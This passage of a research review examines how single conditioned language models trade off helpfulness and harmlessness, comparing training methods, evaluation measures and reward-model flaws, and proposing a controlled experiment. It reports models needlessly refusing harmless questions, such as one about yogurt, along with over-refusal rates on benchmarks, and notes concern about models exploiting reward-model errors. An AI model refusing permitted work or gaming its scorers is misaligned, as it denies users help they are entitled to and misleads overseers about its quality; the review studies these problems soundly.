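| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.024 | 2.186 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume and inner product, so its points formed a better front and suited the weights that produced them. In the plotted results, it matched or exceeded eleven separately trained models, which took 101.94 GPU-hours to train. It stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues re-scored the responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on.

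MAESTRO's advantage, however, is in compromises between the two goals. Bone Soups' best-served return of 2.41 is a weighted average of two scores, so at least one of those scores must be 2.41 or higher. MAESTRO scored at most 1.92 when the prompt put all the weight on either objective. A user who wants only one of the two goals may therefore be better served by merged specialists.

The KL penalty may explain part of this. If a shared model ignored the preference completely, training would give each reward an average weight of one half. Relative to each reward, the same β would then restrain the shared model twice as strongly as a specialist trained on one reward at full weight. Halving β would compensate. When Lee and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, the front improved, which suggests that MAESTRO had only partly learned to use the preference. But they also let the model move further from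 the reference model in those runs, which could account for some of the gain.

The comparison with Panacea needs some caution. Lee and colleagues had no code for it they could run in their setting, so they rebuilt it and tried three learning rates. Their version did worse than Rewarded Soups, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found that Panacea did better.

On the Reddit summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. MAESTRO ranked third on inner product.

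### How average-case training neglects some weights

Lee and colleagues prove that training on the average return over preferences can favour a change that lowers returns for rarely sampled preferences. Suppose 90% of the preference weights drawn in training fall in one region and 10% in another, and a change to the model raises the return by 0.2 in the large region and lowers it by 0.2 in the small one. The average rises by 0.16, so training favours the change, even if the small region already had the lowest returns. In that case, an objective based on the worst-served preference would reject the change. In general, if the small region has probability ε and both changes have size Δ, the average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ.

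The lemma assumes that improving a model's performance in one region worsens it in the other. This isn't true of a flexible, fully trained model, so the lemma applies to models with limited capacity or incomplete training, which includes most real models.

Their experiments with fixed distributions show how much the sampling can matter. With both concentrations at 5, fewer than 0.2% of the weights fall within 0.1 of either end, so in one pass through HH-RLHF's roughly 161,000 training prompts, about 290 would get such a weight. With both concentrations at 0.5, 41% of the weights fall that close to an end.

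Of the three fixed distributions of training weights tested, the one with concentrations of 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness it was the worst, and the front collapsed. Sampling weights near the ends of the range more often restored the front, so the choice of training weights caused this collapse. MAESTRO matched or beat all three distributions on both pairs of objectives. Merged models can be just as sensitive to how they are trained. The front for Bone Soups collapsed at several settings of its training mix, including the recommended one.

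But a low return doesn't necessarily mean a model performs badly for a preference. In the refuse-or-comply example, even a perfect model gets a return of only 0.5 at w = 0.5, compared with 1 at either end. If a model was already perfect at w = 0.5 but got 0.7 out of a possible 0.9 at w = 0.9, an adversary that selected weights only by their returns would still select 0.5 for more training. A better target would be the shortfall from the best achievable return, but measuring that requires a well-trained separate model for each weight.

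The worst-served return also doesn't show whether a model uses the preference. A model that refuses or complies with equal probability, whatever the weight, gets 0.5 for every preference. Its worst-served return equals the perfect model's, and its gap between preferences is 0, compared with 0.5 for the perfect model. The inner product does distinguish them, since over eleven weights it is 0.5 for the random model and 0.77 for the perfect one. Lee and colleagues also warn that a small gap can come from ignoring the preference. MAESTRO still encourages steering, because step 4 rewards each response according to the weight in its own prompt.

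### Models that ignore the preference

MO-ODPO also puts the weight in the prompt, and Gupta and colleagues reported excellent steerability. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with Llama-2-7B and low-rank adapters, the results stayed clustered. They tried three learning rates, three sampling concentrations and two values of β, and rescaled the rewards as the original method does. The front moved outward slightly over four epochs but did not spread.

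They attribute this to their setting, since Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. They suggest the spread depends mainly on how steerable the model is before training. MO-ODPO learns only from which of two responses wins. If a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, about 98% of its response pairs contain two refusals or two full answers, and changing the weight may not change which response wins in those pairs.

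MAESTRO produced a broad front from the same starting model, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation. MAESTRO also learns from the size of the reward differences, and its prompt defines each objective. Without those definitions, its front covered less at the extremes.

A further test shows that the steering came from training. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness, changing only the prompt. They also tried the reverse. The trained models covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the model they had started from, whose responses barely changed under the same prompts. Both pairs include helpfulness, so this is weaker evidence that the steering extends to entirely new objectives.

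### Other causes of collapse

Even a model that follows the weighted objective perfectly may only switch between refusing and complying, as the earlier calculation with a weak KL penalty showed. In *One Model for All*, one objective also dominated in the separate Fishwood agents trained at nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. These agents received no preference as input, so ignoring the preference can't explain the result.

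The front itself can also be small, as in the earlier summarization example, where MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point. How often two scorers agree doesn't reliably predict this. In that example, they ranked pairs of summaries the same way 43.8% of the time. The rate was 43.6% with a different scorer of summary quality, which allowed a short front.

Sometimes changing the preference weight only damages the text. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* gives the example of a user asking whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answer at equal weights is nearly identical to the answer at one extreme, apart from a garbled word and a stray comment marking the end of the output. These answers came from multi-objective decoding, which combines two specialist models' next-token predictions, so the mixing may have caused the damage. A measure that counted different strings would treat the damaged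 answer as a new behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of responses to a single prompt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that always giving one top-scoring response maximizes the expected reward, even if other responses score equally well. A weak KL penalty only partly prevents this loss of variety.

When asked 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Further training with DPO, on responses the model generated as it learned, reduced the variety, although every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective would keep the relative probabilities that equally rewarded responses had in the reference model, so the extra narrowing seems to come from the training process.

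Lanchantin and colleagues increase the variety of responses by changing which ones DPO compares. The preferred response is the rarest one above a quality threshold, and the rejected response is the most common one below another threshold. This produced up to 45.6% more variety than ordinary DPO in the same setting.

A model can be steerable without varying its answers at any one weight. It could give the same cautious answer every time at w = 0.5 and a different one at w = 0.6, which may be what users want. But losing variety during training can do harm if the model stops producing intermediate answers before it has learned which weights they suit.

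Conditioning can restore variety to a model's answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one Qwen3-8B model to play six numbered roles, with a prompt such as "You are role 3". A response that meets a quality threshold earns a bonus for differing from the closest response by any other role. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. One model can therefore learn several distinct behaviours and switch between them when the prompt changes slightly. But the roles have no order, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can move in regular steps between two goals.

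### What average scores at eleven weights hide

Suppose a model's average scores at w = 0.5 lie halfway between those at w = 0 and w = 1. The model might refuse half the prompts and fully answer the rest, choose at random between refusing and answering each time it sees a prompt, or give a careful, partly helpful answer to every prompt. All three behaviours can produce the same point on a plot, so eleven such points can form a smooth front even if no individual response balances helpfulness and harmlessness.

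Lee and colleagues give one example of a balanced response, which advises checking local hunting laws and getting a licence. The example shows that their model can write such answers, but not how often it does.

*Beyond Compromise* gives slightly more information because it reports the spread of scores across test responses for models trained at equal weights. Its own method averaged 0.18 for harmlessness (standard deviation 1.54), while its two single-objective models averaged 1.12 and −1.23 (standard deviations 1.42 and 1.31). Choosing randomly between those two models, in proportions that average 0.18, would give a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the trained model's scores varied less than that mixture's would. However, the standard deviation combines differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, so we can't tell from it how consistently the model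 answers any one prompt.

The spread matters because the method's training rule could favour extremes. When a response does well on one objective and badly on the other, the rule discounts the bad result. Suppose a response has an advantage of +0.9 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. At equal weights, a weighted sum gives −0.05, which discourages the response. With the sigmoid's temperature set to 1, the discount raises the total to about +0.16, which encourages it. A refusal with the two advantages swapped gets the same total. The rule is meant to get training past poor compromises, but it could also make a model alternate between full answers and refusals.

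Comparing the conditioned model with separately trained models has a different limit. If the separate models also maximize weighted sums, matching them shows only that the conditioned model reaches supported points. In the example where partial help scores (0.4, 0.4), a perfect conditioned model and eleven perfect separate models would agree at every weight, and none would give partial help. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only supported points. These points make up the whole front if the model can represent mixtures of its own policies, but they call this assumption an idealization for any single model.

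Matching the separate models is also weak evidence if those models stopped short of their optimum. Lee and colleagues note that the largest gap between the conditioned model and the separate models is a lower limit on the conditioned model's true shortfall, so a small gap doesn't rule out a large shortfall.

### Does a user need more than a few behaviours?

If users' preferences are weighted sums of helpfulness and harmlessness, a few policies may be enough. Suppose the front is a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and a developer keeps only the two ends and the middle point, (0.71, 0.71). The best of these three policies falls at most 7.6% short of the highest possible return, which happens when the weight on helpfulness is about 0.29 or 0.71. With five policies spread evenly along the curve, the largest shortfall is 1.9%.

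The reason is that a policy that is best at one weight is nearly best at similar weights.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* turns this idea into a method called PALM, which builds a small portfolio of policies:

1. Make a grid of preference weights, spaced more closely where an objective has a small share.
2. Train a policy for one of the weights.
3. Use the policies trained so far to calculate an upper limit on the best possible return at every other weight.
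4. Where no existing policy comes close enough to that limit, train another one, and repeat step 3.
5. Remove policies that the others make redundant.

Step 3 works because the best return at an intermediate weight can't exceed the corresponding weighted average of the best returns on either side. In the refuse-or-comply example, the best return is 1 at w = 0 and 0.5 at w = 0.5, so at w = 0.25 it can't exceed their average, 0.75. Refusing already earns 0.75 there, so PALM doesn't need to train a policy for that weight.

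With d objectives and tolerances μ and α, the number of policies is at most:

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

For every weight, at least one of these policies has a return no lower than:

(1 − 2μ) · best return − 3dα · R_max − 2μ · f_max

R_max is the largest total size of the expected rewards that any policy can obtain, and f_max is the largest KL cost. The guarantee requires both to be finite and the best return to be non-negative at every weight. It also assumes that training finds the best policy each time PALM requires one. If it doesn't, the training error adds to the loss.

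The bound is very loose. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, it allows 1,109 policies for two objectives and more than 900,000 for three, but the experiments needed far fewer. The table shows the largest percentage loss at any test weight, compared with a policy made for that weight.

| Task | Objectives | Policies kept | Largest loss, PALM | Largest loss, evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and safety | 2 | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
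| Helpfulness and safety | 2 | 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 2 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Brief and helpful mathematics answers | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 3 | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Four qualities from the HelpSteer task | 4 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

PALM trained more policies than it kept. For HelpSteer, it started from a grid of 14,911 weights, trained 11 or 12 policies in each run of the experiment and kept five. The portfolios with evenly spaced weights required training only the policies that were kept.

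The mathematics and HelpSteer results come from policies trained for each weight. The other two tasks used multi-objective decoding, so the baseline at each test weight was the decoding method's output. A loss near zero on those tasks could mean that four policies are enough for every user, or that the intermediate mixtures were no better than the stored policies. The second explanation is plausible because intermediate mixtures often did worse than the specialists in the earlier BeaverTails results.

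The portfolio result also depends on users being satisfied with a high weighted return. Suppose a user needs a harmlessness score of at least 0.9 and wants as much help as possible within that limit. The quarter-circle front contains a policy that scores 0.44 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. But the only one of the three stored policies that meets the requirement scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness.

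## Do reward-model scores show the real trade-off?

Published fronts nearly always show reward-model scores, often from the same reward models that supplied the training rewards. A model that covers such a front can move between high helpfulness scores and high harmlessness scores. Whether people would see the same trade-off in its answers depends on how accurate the scores are, which prompts they are averaged over, and what kinds of response the model can write.

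### Scoring the same responses again

Lee and colleagues checked their fronts by scoring the methods' existing responses with a second pair of reward models, which had not been used in training. Every method had been trained with the same first pair, both built on GPT-2 Large. One of these reward models was trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness comparisons.

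MAESTRO, the conditioned model trained most on the preferences where it performs worst, still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC, which is trained to generate responses with requested scores, had a front well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

Lee and colleagues attribute RiC's fall to its training, which teaches the model to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards responses that its training reward models score highly. RiC already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails under the original reward models, so switching to new ones doesn't explain the whole gap.

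The second test makes it less likely that MAESTRO leads only because it exploits the errors of one pair of reward models. It can't rule out errors that both pairs share, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

### Refusals of harmless questions

The unseen scorers also revealed a problem with every method on HH-RLHF. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer gave these refusals positive scores, but the unseen scorer gave them negative ones. In the harmlessness-heavy half of each front, putting more weight on harmlessness lowered both the harmlessness and helpfulness scores under the unseen scorers.

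The models had followed their training objective, and they had responded to the preference weight. The fault lay in the harmlessness scores.

The problem probably began in the data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 HH-RLHF responses that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the assistant had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or saying that it didn't understand. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn to give high harmlessness scores to responses that fail to answer.

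The harmlessness data also contain few ordinary questions, because the workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Food is a common topic in the helpfulness data, but a scorer trained only on the harmlessness data would have had few training examples showing that refusing a question about yogurt is a mistake.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small language models on the data with DPO and tested them on XSTest, the benchmark for exaggerated caution. Trained on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe prompts. Trained on the full data, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the safe ones. It had learned something about which prompts were dangerous, but also to refuse more often in general. Among safe prompts that mentioned a social group, it refused 92% of those with "African American" and 20% of those with "older". The test counted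 replies as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry", including replies in which the model apologized for not understanding.

Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful, so refusing is correct. But their example from BeaverTails is the question about animals to hunt, which the model refuses at full harmlessness weight even though hunting is legal in many places. The dataset therefore isn't free of such refusals, though one example isn't enough to tell how common they are.

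### How the mix of prompts shapes a front

On a harmless prompt, the two goals need not conflict. A good answer scores (1, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, while a refusal scores (0, 1). On a harmful prompt, a full answer scores (1, 0) and a refusal scores (0, 1).

Suppose half the test prompts are harmless and half are harmful. One model refuses a random share of all prompts, while another refuses only harmful ones. The table shows each model's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores as it refuses more prompts.

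| Share of harmful prompts refused | Refuses at random | Tells the prompts apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| 100% | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Both models trace a straight, evenly spaced line on which helpfulness falls as harmlessness rises. The model that distinguishes between the prompts dominates every point on the random model's line except the first. Seen alone, though, the random model's line looks like a well-covered front, and it even looks broader than the other line because helpfulness falls all the way to 0. Hypervolume is higher for the model that distinguishes between the prompts (0.875 against 0.75, with the reference point at (0, 0)), but this comparison is possible only if someone has trained that model.

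Averaging the scores separately for the two kinds of prompt would make the random model easy to spot. On harmless prompts, it moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1), losing all its helpfulness with no gain in harmlessness.

The front also depends on the proportion of harmless prompts. If 90% of the prompts are harmless, the best possible front runs only from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1), but if 10% are, it runs from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1). The same model can therefore appear to have a severe trade-off on a dataset of dangerous requests and almost none in everyday use.

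A faulty scorer can create a conflict on the harmless prompts as well. Suppose the harmlessness scorer gives a good answer to a harmless question 0.5 instead of 1, but still gives a refusal 1. Answering then scores w + 0.5 · (1 − w), and refusing scores 1 − w. Refusing scores higher when w is below 1/3, so a perfectly trained model would refuse every harmless question across a third of the weight range. On the faulty scores, this would look like a legitimate end of the front.

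### Refusing more is different from refusing better

Tests of over-refusal measure the two kinds of prompt separately. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests for *RefusalBench*. Within each set, only the target protein changes, from an ordinary human protein (benign) to one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) and then to one under the strictest controls, such as a toxin (dual-use). They ran 19 models on every request five times in May 2026.

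They measure how well a model tells the levels apart with Youden's J, which is its refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on benign requests. A model that refuses at random scores 0 however often it refuses, and one that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones scores 1.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
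| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi refused almost everything and DeepSeek almost nothing, yet they were about equally poor at telling the requests apart. Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, which already refused 100% of dual-use requests.

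Youden's J counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, but a biologist might disagree because these requests had a legitimate research framing. The results also describe whole products, not just language models. Of the Anthropic models' refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this fits a filter with a few standard refusals better than a model judging each case. Such a filter could block an answer that a conditioned model would have given at the user's chosen weight.

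Similar differences appear among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 of them and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. The table shows results for four models on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and a smaller set of toxic prompts.

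| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures at a similar size, so Llama's extra refusals weren't necessary for safety. Airavata refused needlessly and also produced harmful text. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can cause this combination. In that paper, a model trained on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data refused to write code but still produced harmful text.

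An individual model may still have a trade-off despite the missing correlation. If a model can't distinguish two requests, making it more cautious also makes it somewhat less helpful. Comparing models that differ in this ability hides the trade-off within each one.

The audit also shows that measurement is weakest for harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose figures had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about partial disclaimers, indirect assistance and answers that opened with a safety warning, which are the responses that would fill the middle of a trade-off front.

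One of the researchers reviewed 50 of the disagreements and reported agreeing with the first judge in 94% of them and with the second in 82%. The two figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case, so the review doesn't show which judge is more reliable.

### Safe completions

The trade-off front also depends on which responses a model has learned to write. A model that can only refuse or comply can adjust the balance on a single prompt only by changing how often it does each. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer as fully as is safe.

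Their example is a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either refuse or comply, gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering problem but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 responded to the engineering version by withholding the numbers, explaining why, pointing to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offering a circuit template with the values left blank.

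The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning gives each response a reward of

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. In the earlier three-response example, refusing, complying and a coin toss between them all earn 0, while partial help earns 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. The product therefore selects the answer that no weighted sum could. But it has no preference weight, so it trains the model for one balance and not a range.

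The definition of helpfulness also changed. A response can now earn a high h either by fulfilling the request or by helping indirectly, for example with a clear explanation and a safer alternative, so a well-written refusal is no longer at (0, 1). This broader definition explains some of the front's apparent movement.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Safe-completion training improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and left it about the same when the intent was plainly benign or malicious, except for a small drop on malicious prompts about illicit activity. On a four-point scale, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point for malicious prompts and slightly for the others.

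The helpfulness averages leave out unsafe responses, so they may cover somewhat different prompts for the two versions. Human reviewers avoided this problem by comparing both versions on the same 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

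Later methods keep the refusal but make it more useful. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* had already multiplied safety by helpfulness, after adding a constant to each so that a plain refusal still received some reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Partial answers may score too low

Reward models can undervalue these intermediate responses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to adopt a benign or malicious motive for each ambiguous request and judge the replies. People liked full answers most, whatever the motive. They next preferred general information without actionable details, which lowered their ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

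The same researchers used five reward models and GPT-4o to score the five kinds of reply. These scorers often ranked the partial answer lowest among the alternatives to a full answer.

Such an error could change the shape of a front. If people would score partial help at (0.6, 0.6) instead of the (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier example, it should win at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The apparent non-convex region for single responses may then be a mistake in the scores.

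The study doesn't establish that reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness make this mistake, because its scorers gave one overall score. Its participants judged their own experience rather than the danger to others, which is why they liked full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. The study's partial answers were also deliberately vague and didn't disclose this, whereas GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics states what it leaves out.

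### Does the front move as models improve?

For a given class of models, set of prompts and pair of scorers, the front is fixed, and no training method can change it. The controlled safe-completion experiment probably didn't move this front. Both versions had the same architecture, which could presumably have produced the better responses all along, though refusal training didn't achieve them. The experiment improved the best known set of results, which is all researchers can plot for a large language model.

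More capable models can move the front itself, since they can distinguish more kinds of request and write better partial answers. The OR-Bench results are consistent with this, although newer models also have different safety training. From Qwen-1.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful compliance fell from 4.30% to 0.16% with no increase in over-refusal. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal fell from 11.12% to 3.67% with no clear change in harmful compliance. But the newer of the two Opus models was worse on one measure and no better on the other.

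Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the HH-RLHF work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or a downside of safety. They argue that researchers have come to treat the trade-off as inevitable, even where it results from poor data or oversimplified objectives. The yogurt refusals support this argument, because better scoring would remove that conflict without loss of safety.

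The pyrotechnics request is harder because a licensed display operator and someone building a bomb could send the same words, and the exact figures would help both. A better model can give the operator more useful general advice, but without information about who is asking, it still has to choose how much detail to give.

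## What experiment would show whether one model covers the front?

When a conditioned model never delivers some balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, the balance may not exist, the training objective may not select it, or the model may not have learned to produce it. All three causes can give the same plot, and the usual measures can't distinguish them, but the two tests proposed below could. These tests have not been published as experiments, although earlier studies have carried out parts of them.

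### What the usual measures miss

Hypervolume, the area that a set of results dominates, combines the quality of the results with their spread. With the reference point at (0, 0), a single result at (0.7, 0.7) has a hypervolume of 0.49. Eleven evenly spaced results on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) have only 0.45, although only they give users a choice. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking, with 2.89 for the single result and 3.45 for the eleven.

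Lee and colleagues place their reference point slightly below the worst score any compared method got on each objective. Adding one poor method to such a comparison could therefore change how the others rank.

The table applies hypervolume and four other measures to four invented models at eleven evenly spaced weights w. The first always gives a careful answer that scores (0.7, 0.7). The second complies with probability w and otherwise refuses. The third refuses below w = 0.5, complies above it, and does either with equal probability at 0.5. The fourth reverses the user's requested weighting, complying with probability 1 − w and otherwise refusing.

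| Model | Hypervolume | Inner product | Expected utility | Best-to-worst gap | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | undefined |
| Follows the weight | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two main behaviours | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 |

The inner product (the average weighted score at the stated weights) is the same for the model that never changes its answer and the model that follows the weight exactly. It is highest for the model with two main behaviours, because on a straight front one end always scores at least as high as any point in between.

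Expected utility is the average value users get if each picks the best result in the whole set. Here each user values a result by a weighted sum of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the users are spread evenly over the eleven weights. The measure assumes users can find the result they want, so the reversed model gets the same value as the model that follows the weight.

Expected utility also depends on which users the researcher imagines. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) replaced weighted sums with random utility functions that rise with every objective, though they note that these functions lean towards avoiding risk. They then measured the most utility that any of these users would lose by having a method's results instead of the true front. They didn't know the true front, so they pooled the best results of all the methods they compared, which means their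 measure can't detect a balance that every method missed.

The model that ignores the preference has the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served preferences. On the Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues used, RiC also had the smallest gap of five methods, at 1.32, but its inner product was 0.33, about half of Panacea's 0.67.

The ordering score from GraphAllocBench ignores how far the scores move, so it hardly penalizes the model with two main behaviours.

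### When distance to the front looks good

Another common measure is the average distance from each point on a known front to the model's nearest result. Roy, Bacon and colleagues (2023) show in *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* how this measure can mislead. They trained two models to design molecules that score well on drug-likeness and on predicted binding to a protein. One model received preference weights, and the other received a target direction, which fixes the desired ratio between the two scores.

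They then made the front harder to cover by setting the reward to zero for every molecule whose scores fell in a chosen region, and kept everything else the same. The table shows averages over three seeds. The evenness measure is the entropy of the results along the front, which is highest when every part of the front has the same number of molecules.

| Front | Model receives | Distance (lower is better) | Evenness (higher is better) | Correlation with the request |
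|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Weights | 0.087 | 2.17 | 0.91 |
| Unrestricted | Target direction | 0.095 | 2.47 | 0.97 |
| One inward curve | Weights | 0.272 | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| One inward curve | Target direction | 0.266 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| Several inward curves | Weights | 0.152 | 1.87 | 0.70 |
| Several inward curves | Target direction | 0.173 | 2.38 | 0.95 |

When the front curved inward in several places, the weight-conditioned model came closer to it on average, even though most of its molecules clustered near the ends. These models sample molecules in proportion to their reward instead of always choosing the best, so a few landed in the middle. One nearby molecule is enough to make the distance small, but a user who asks for a middle balance would rarely get it.

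The correlations are less comparable because a target direction describes the scores the user wants, while a weight only specifies how much each objective matters. Even a perfect weight-conditioned model might therefore not have a correlation of 1.

### Measuring error in single responses

If users request scores directly, researchers can measure how far each response lands from the request. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for rewriting tasks. Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They call the distance between the requested and actual scores the steering error, and they split it into two parts:

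- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- **Orthogonality** is the unrequested change, divided by the size of the whole change. It measures side effects.

Suppose a text scores (0.4, 0.4) on difficulty and formality, and the user wants (0.7, 0.4). If the model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6), it has raised difficulty by two-thirds of the requested amount and also made the text more formal. The steering error is 0.22, miscalibration is 0.33 and orthogonality is 0.71.

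Side effects of that size were typical. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median orthogonality of the Llama models, at 0.72. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing scores at random. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Chang and colleagues also sampled many responses to each request and kept the one that matched the request most closely. This reduced the error, whereas rewording the prompt did not. The models could often produce a suitable response but did not do so reliably. The same check can show whether a conditioned model has lost the ability to give partial help or just rarely gives it.

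### First test: a text task with a known front

Each prompt contains five invented facts about a fictional person and asks for a description. A program counts how many of the facts appear in the answer. The facts are unusual names and numbers, so the program can find them by exact matching. Chang and colleagues point out that with rule-based scoring, a failure must come from the model and not from a learned scorer.

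The number of facts determines both scores. More facts make an answer more helpful but reveal more about the person, which is the proxy for harm. The last two columns show the preference weights at which each number of facts gives the best single response.

| Facts listed | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Best weighted sum | Lowest Tchebycheff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | below 0.25 | below 0.09 |
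| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | never | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | never | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | above 0.75 | above 0.91 |

No response dominates another, so all six are on the front for single responses. But the responses that list two or three facts fall below the straight line between the one that lists one and the one that lists four, so the front is non-convex there by design.

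The test has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model until it lists each number of facts equally often. Check that it can also list an exact number when told to. This ensures that a missing response isn't one the model never knew how to give.
2. Train a copy of this model with each of the five objectives in the next table, using the same number of responses, the same KL penalty and five seeds. During training, vary the weight, floor or target and state it in the prompt.
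3. Test each model on 500 unseen records at 41 evenly spaced weights, some of which were left out of training. For the other two objectives, use 41 floors or targets. Record how many facts each answer lists, not just the average scores.
4. Where a model rarely gives the best response, draw 128 answers to the same prompt and check whether any of them is that response.
5. Repeat the test with the scores for two and three facts raised to (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5), so that the front bulges outwards everywhere.

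Because there are only six kinds of response, we can calculate the best policy for each objective exactly. The table shows how often each of these policies would list two or three facts, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The starting model does so 33% of the time. The floor objective is helpfulness minus five times any shortfall below the required harmlessness. The target objective penalizes the squared distance from the requested scores.

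| Training objective | Request | Lists two or three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w = 0.5 | 11% |
| Tchebycheff cost of average scores | w = 0.5 | 21% |
| Tchebycheff cost of each response | w = 0.5 | 72% |
| Harmlessness floor for each response | at least 0.5 | 88% |
| Target scores for each response | (0.5, 0.5) | 97% |

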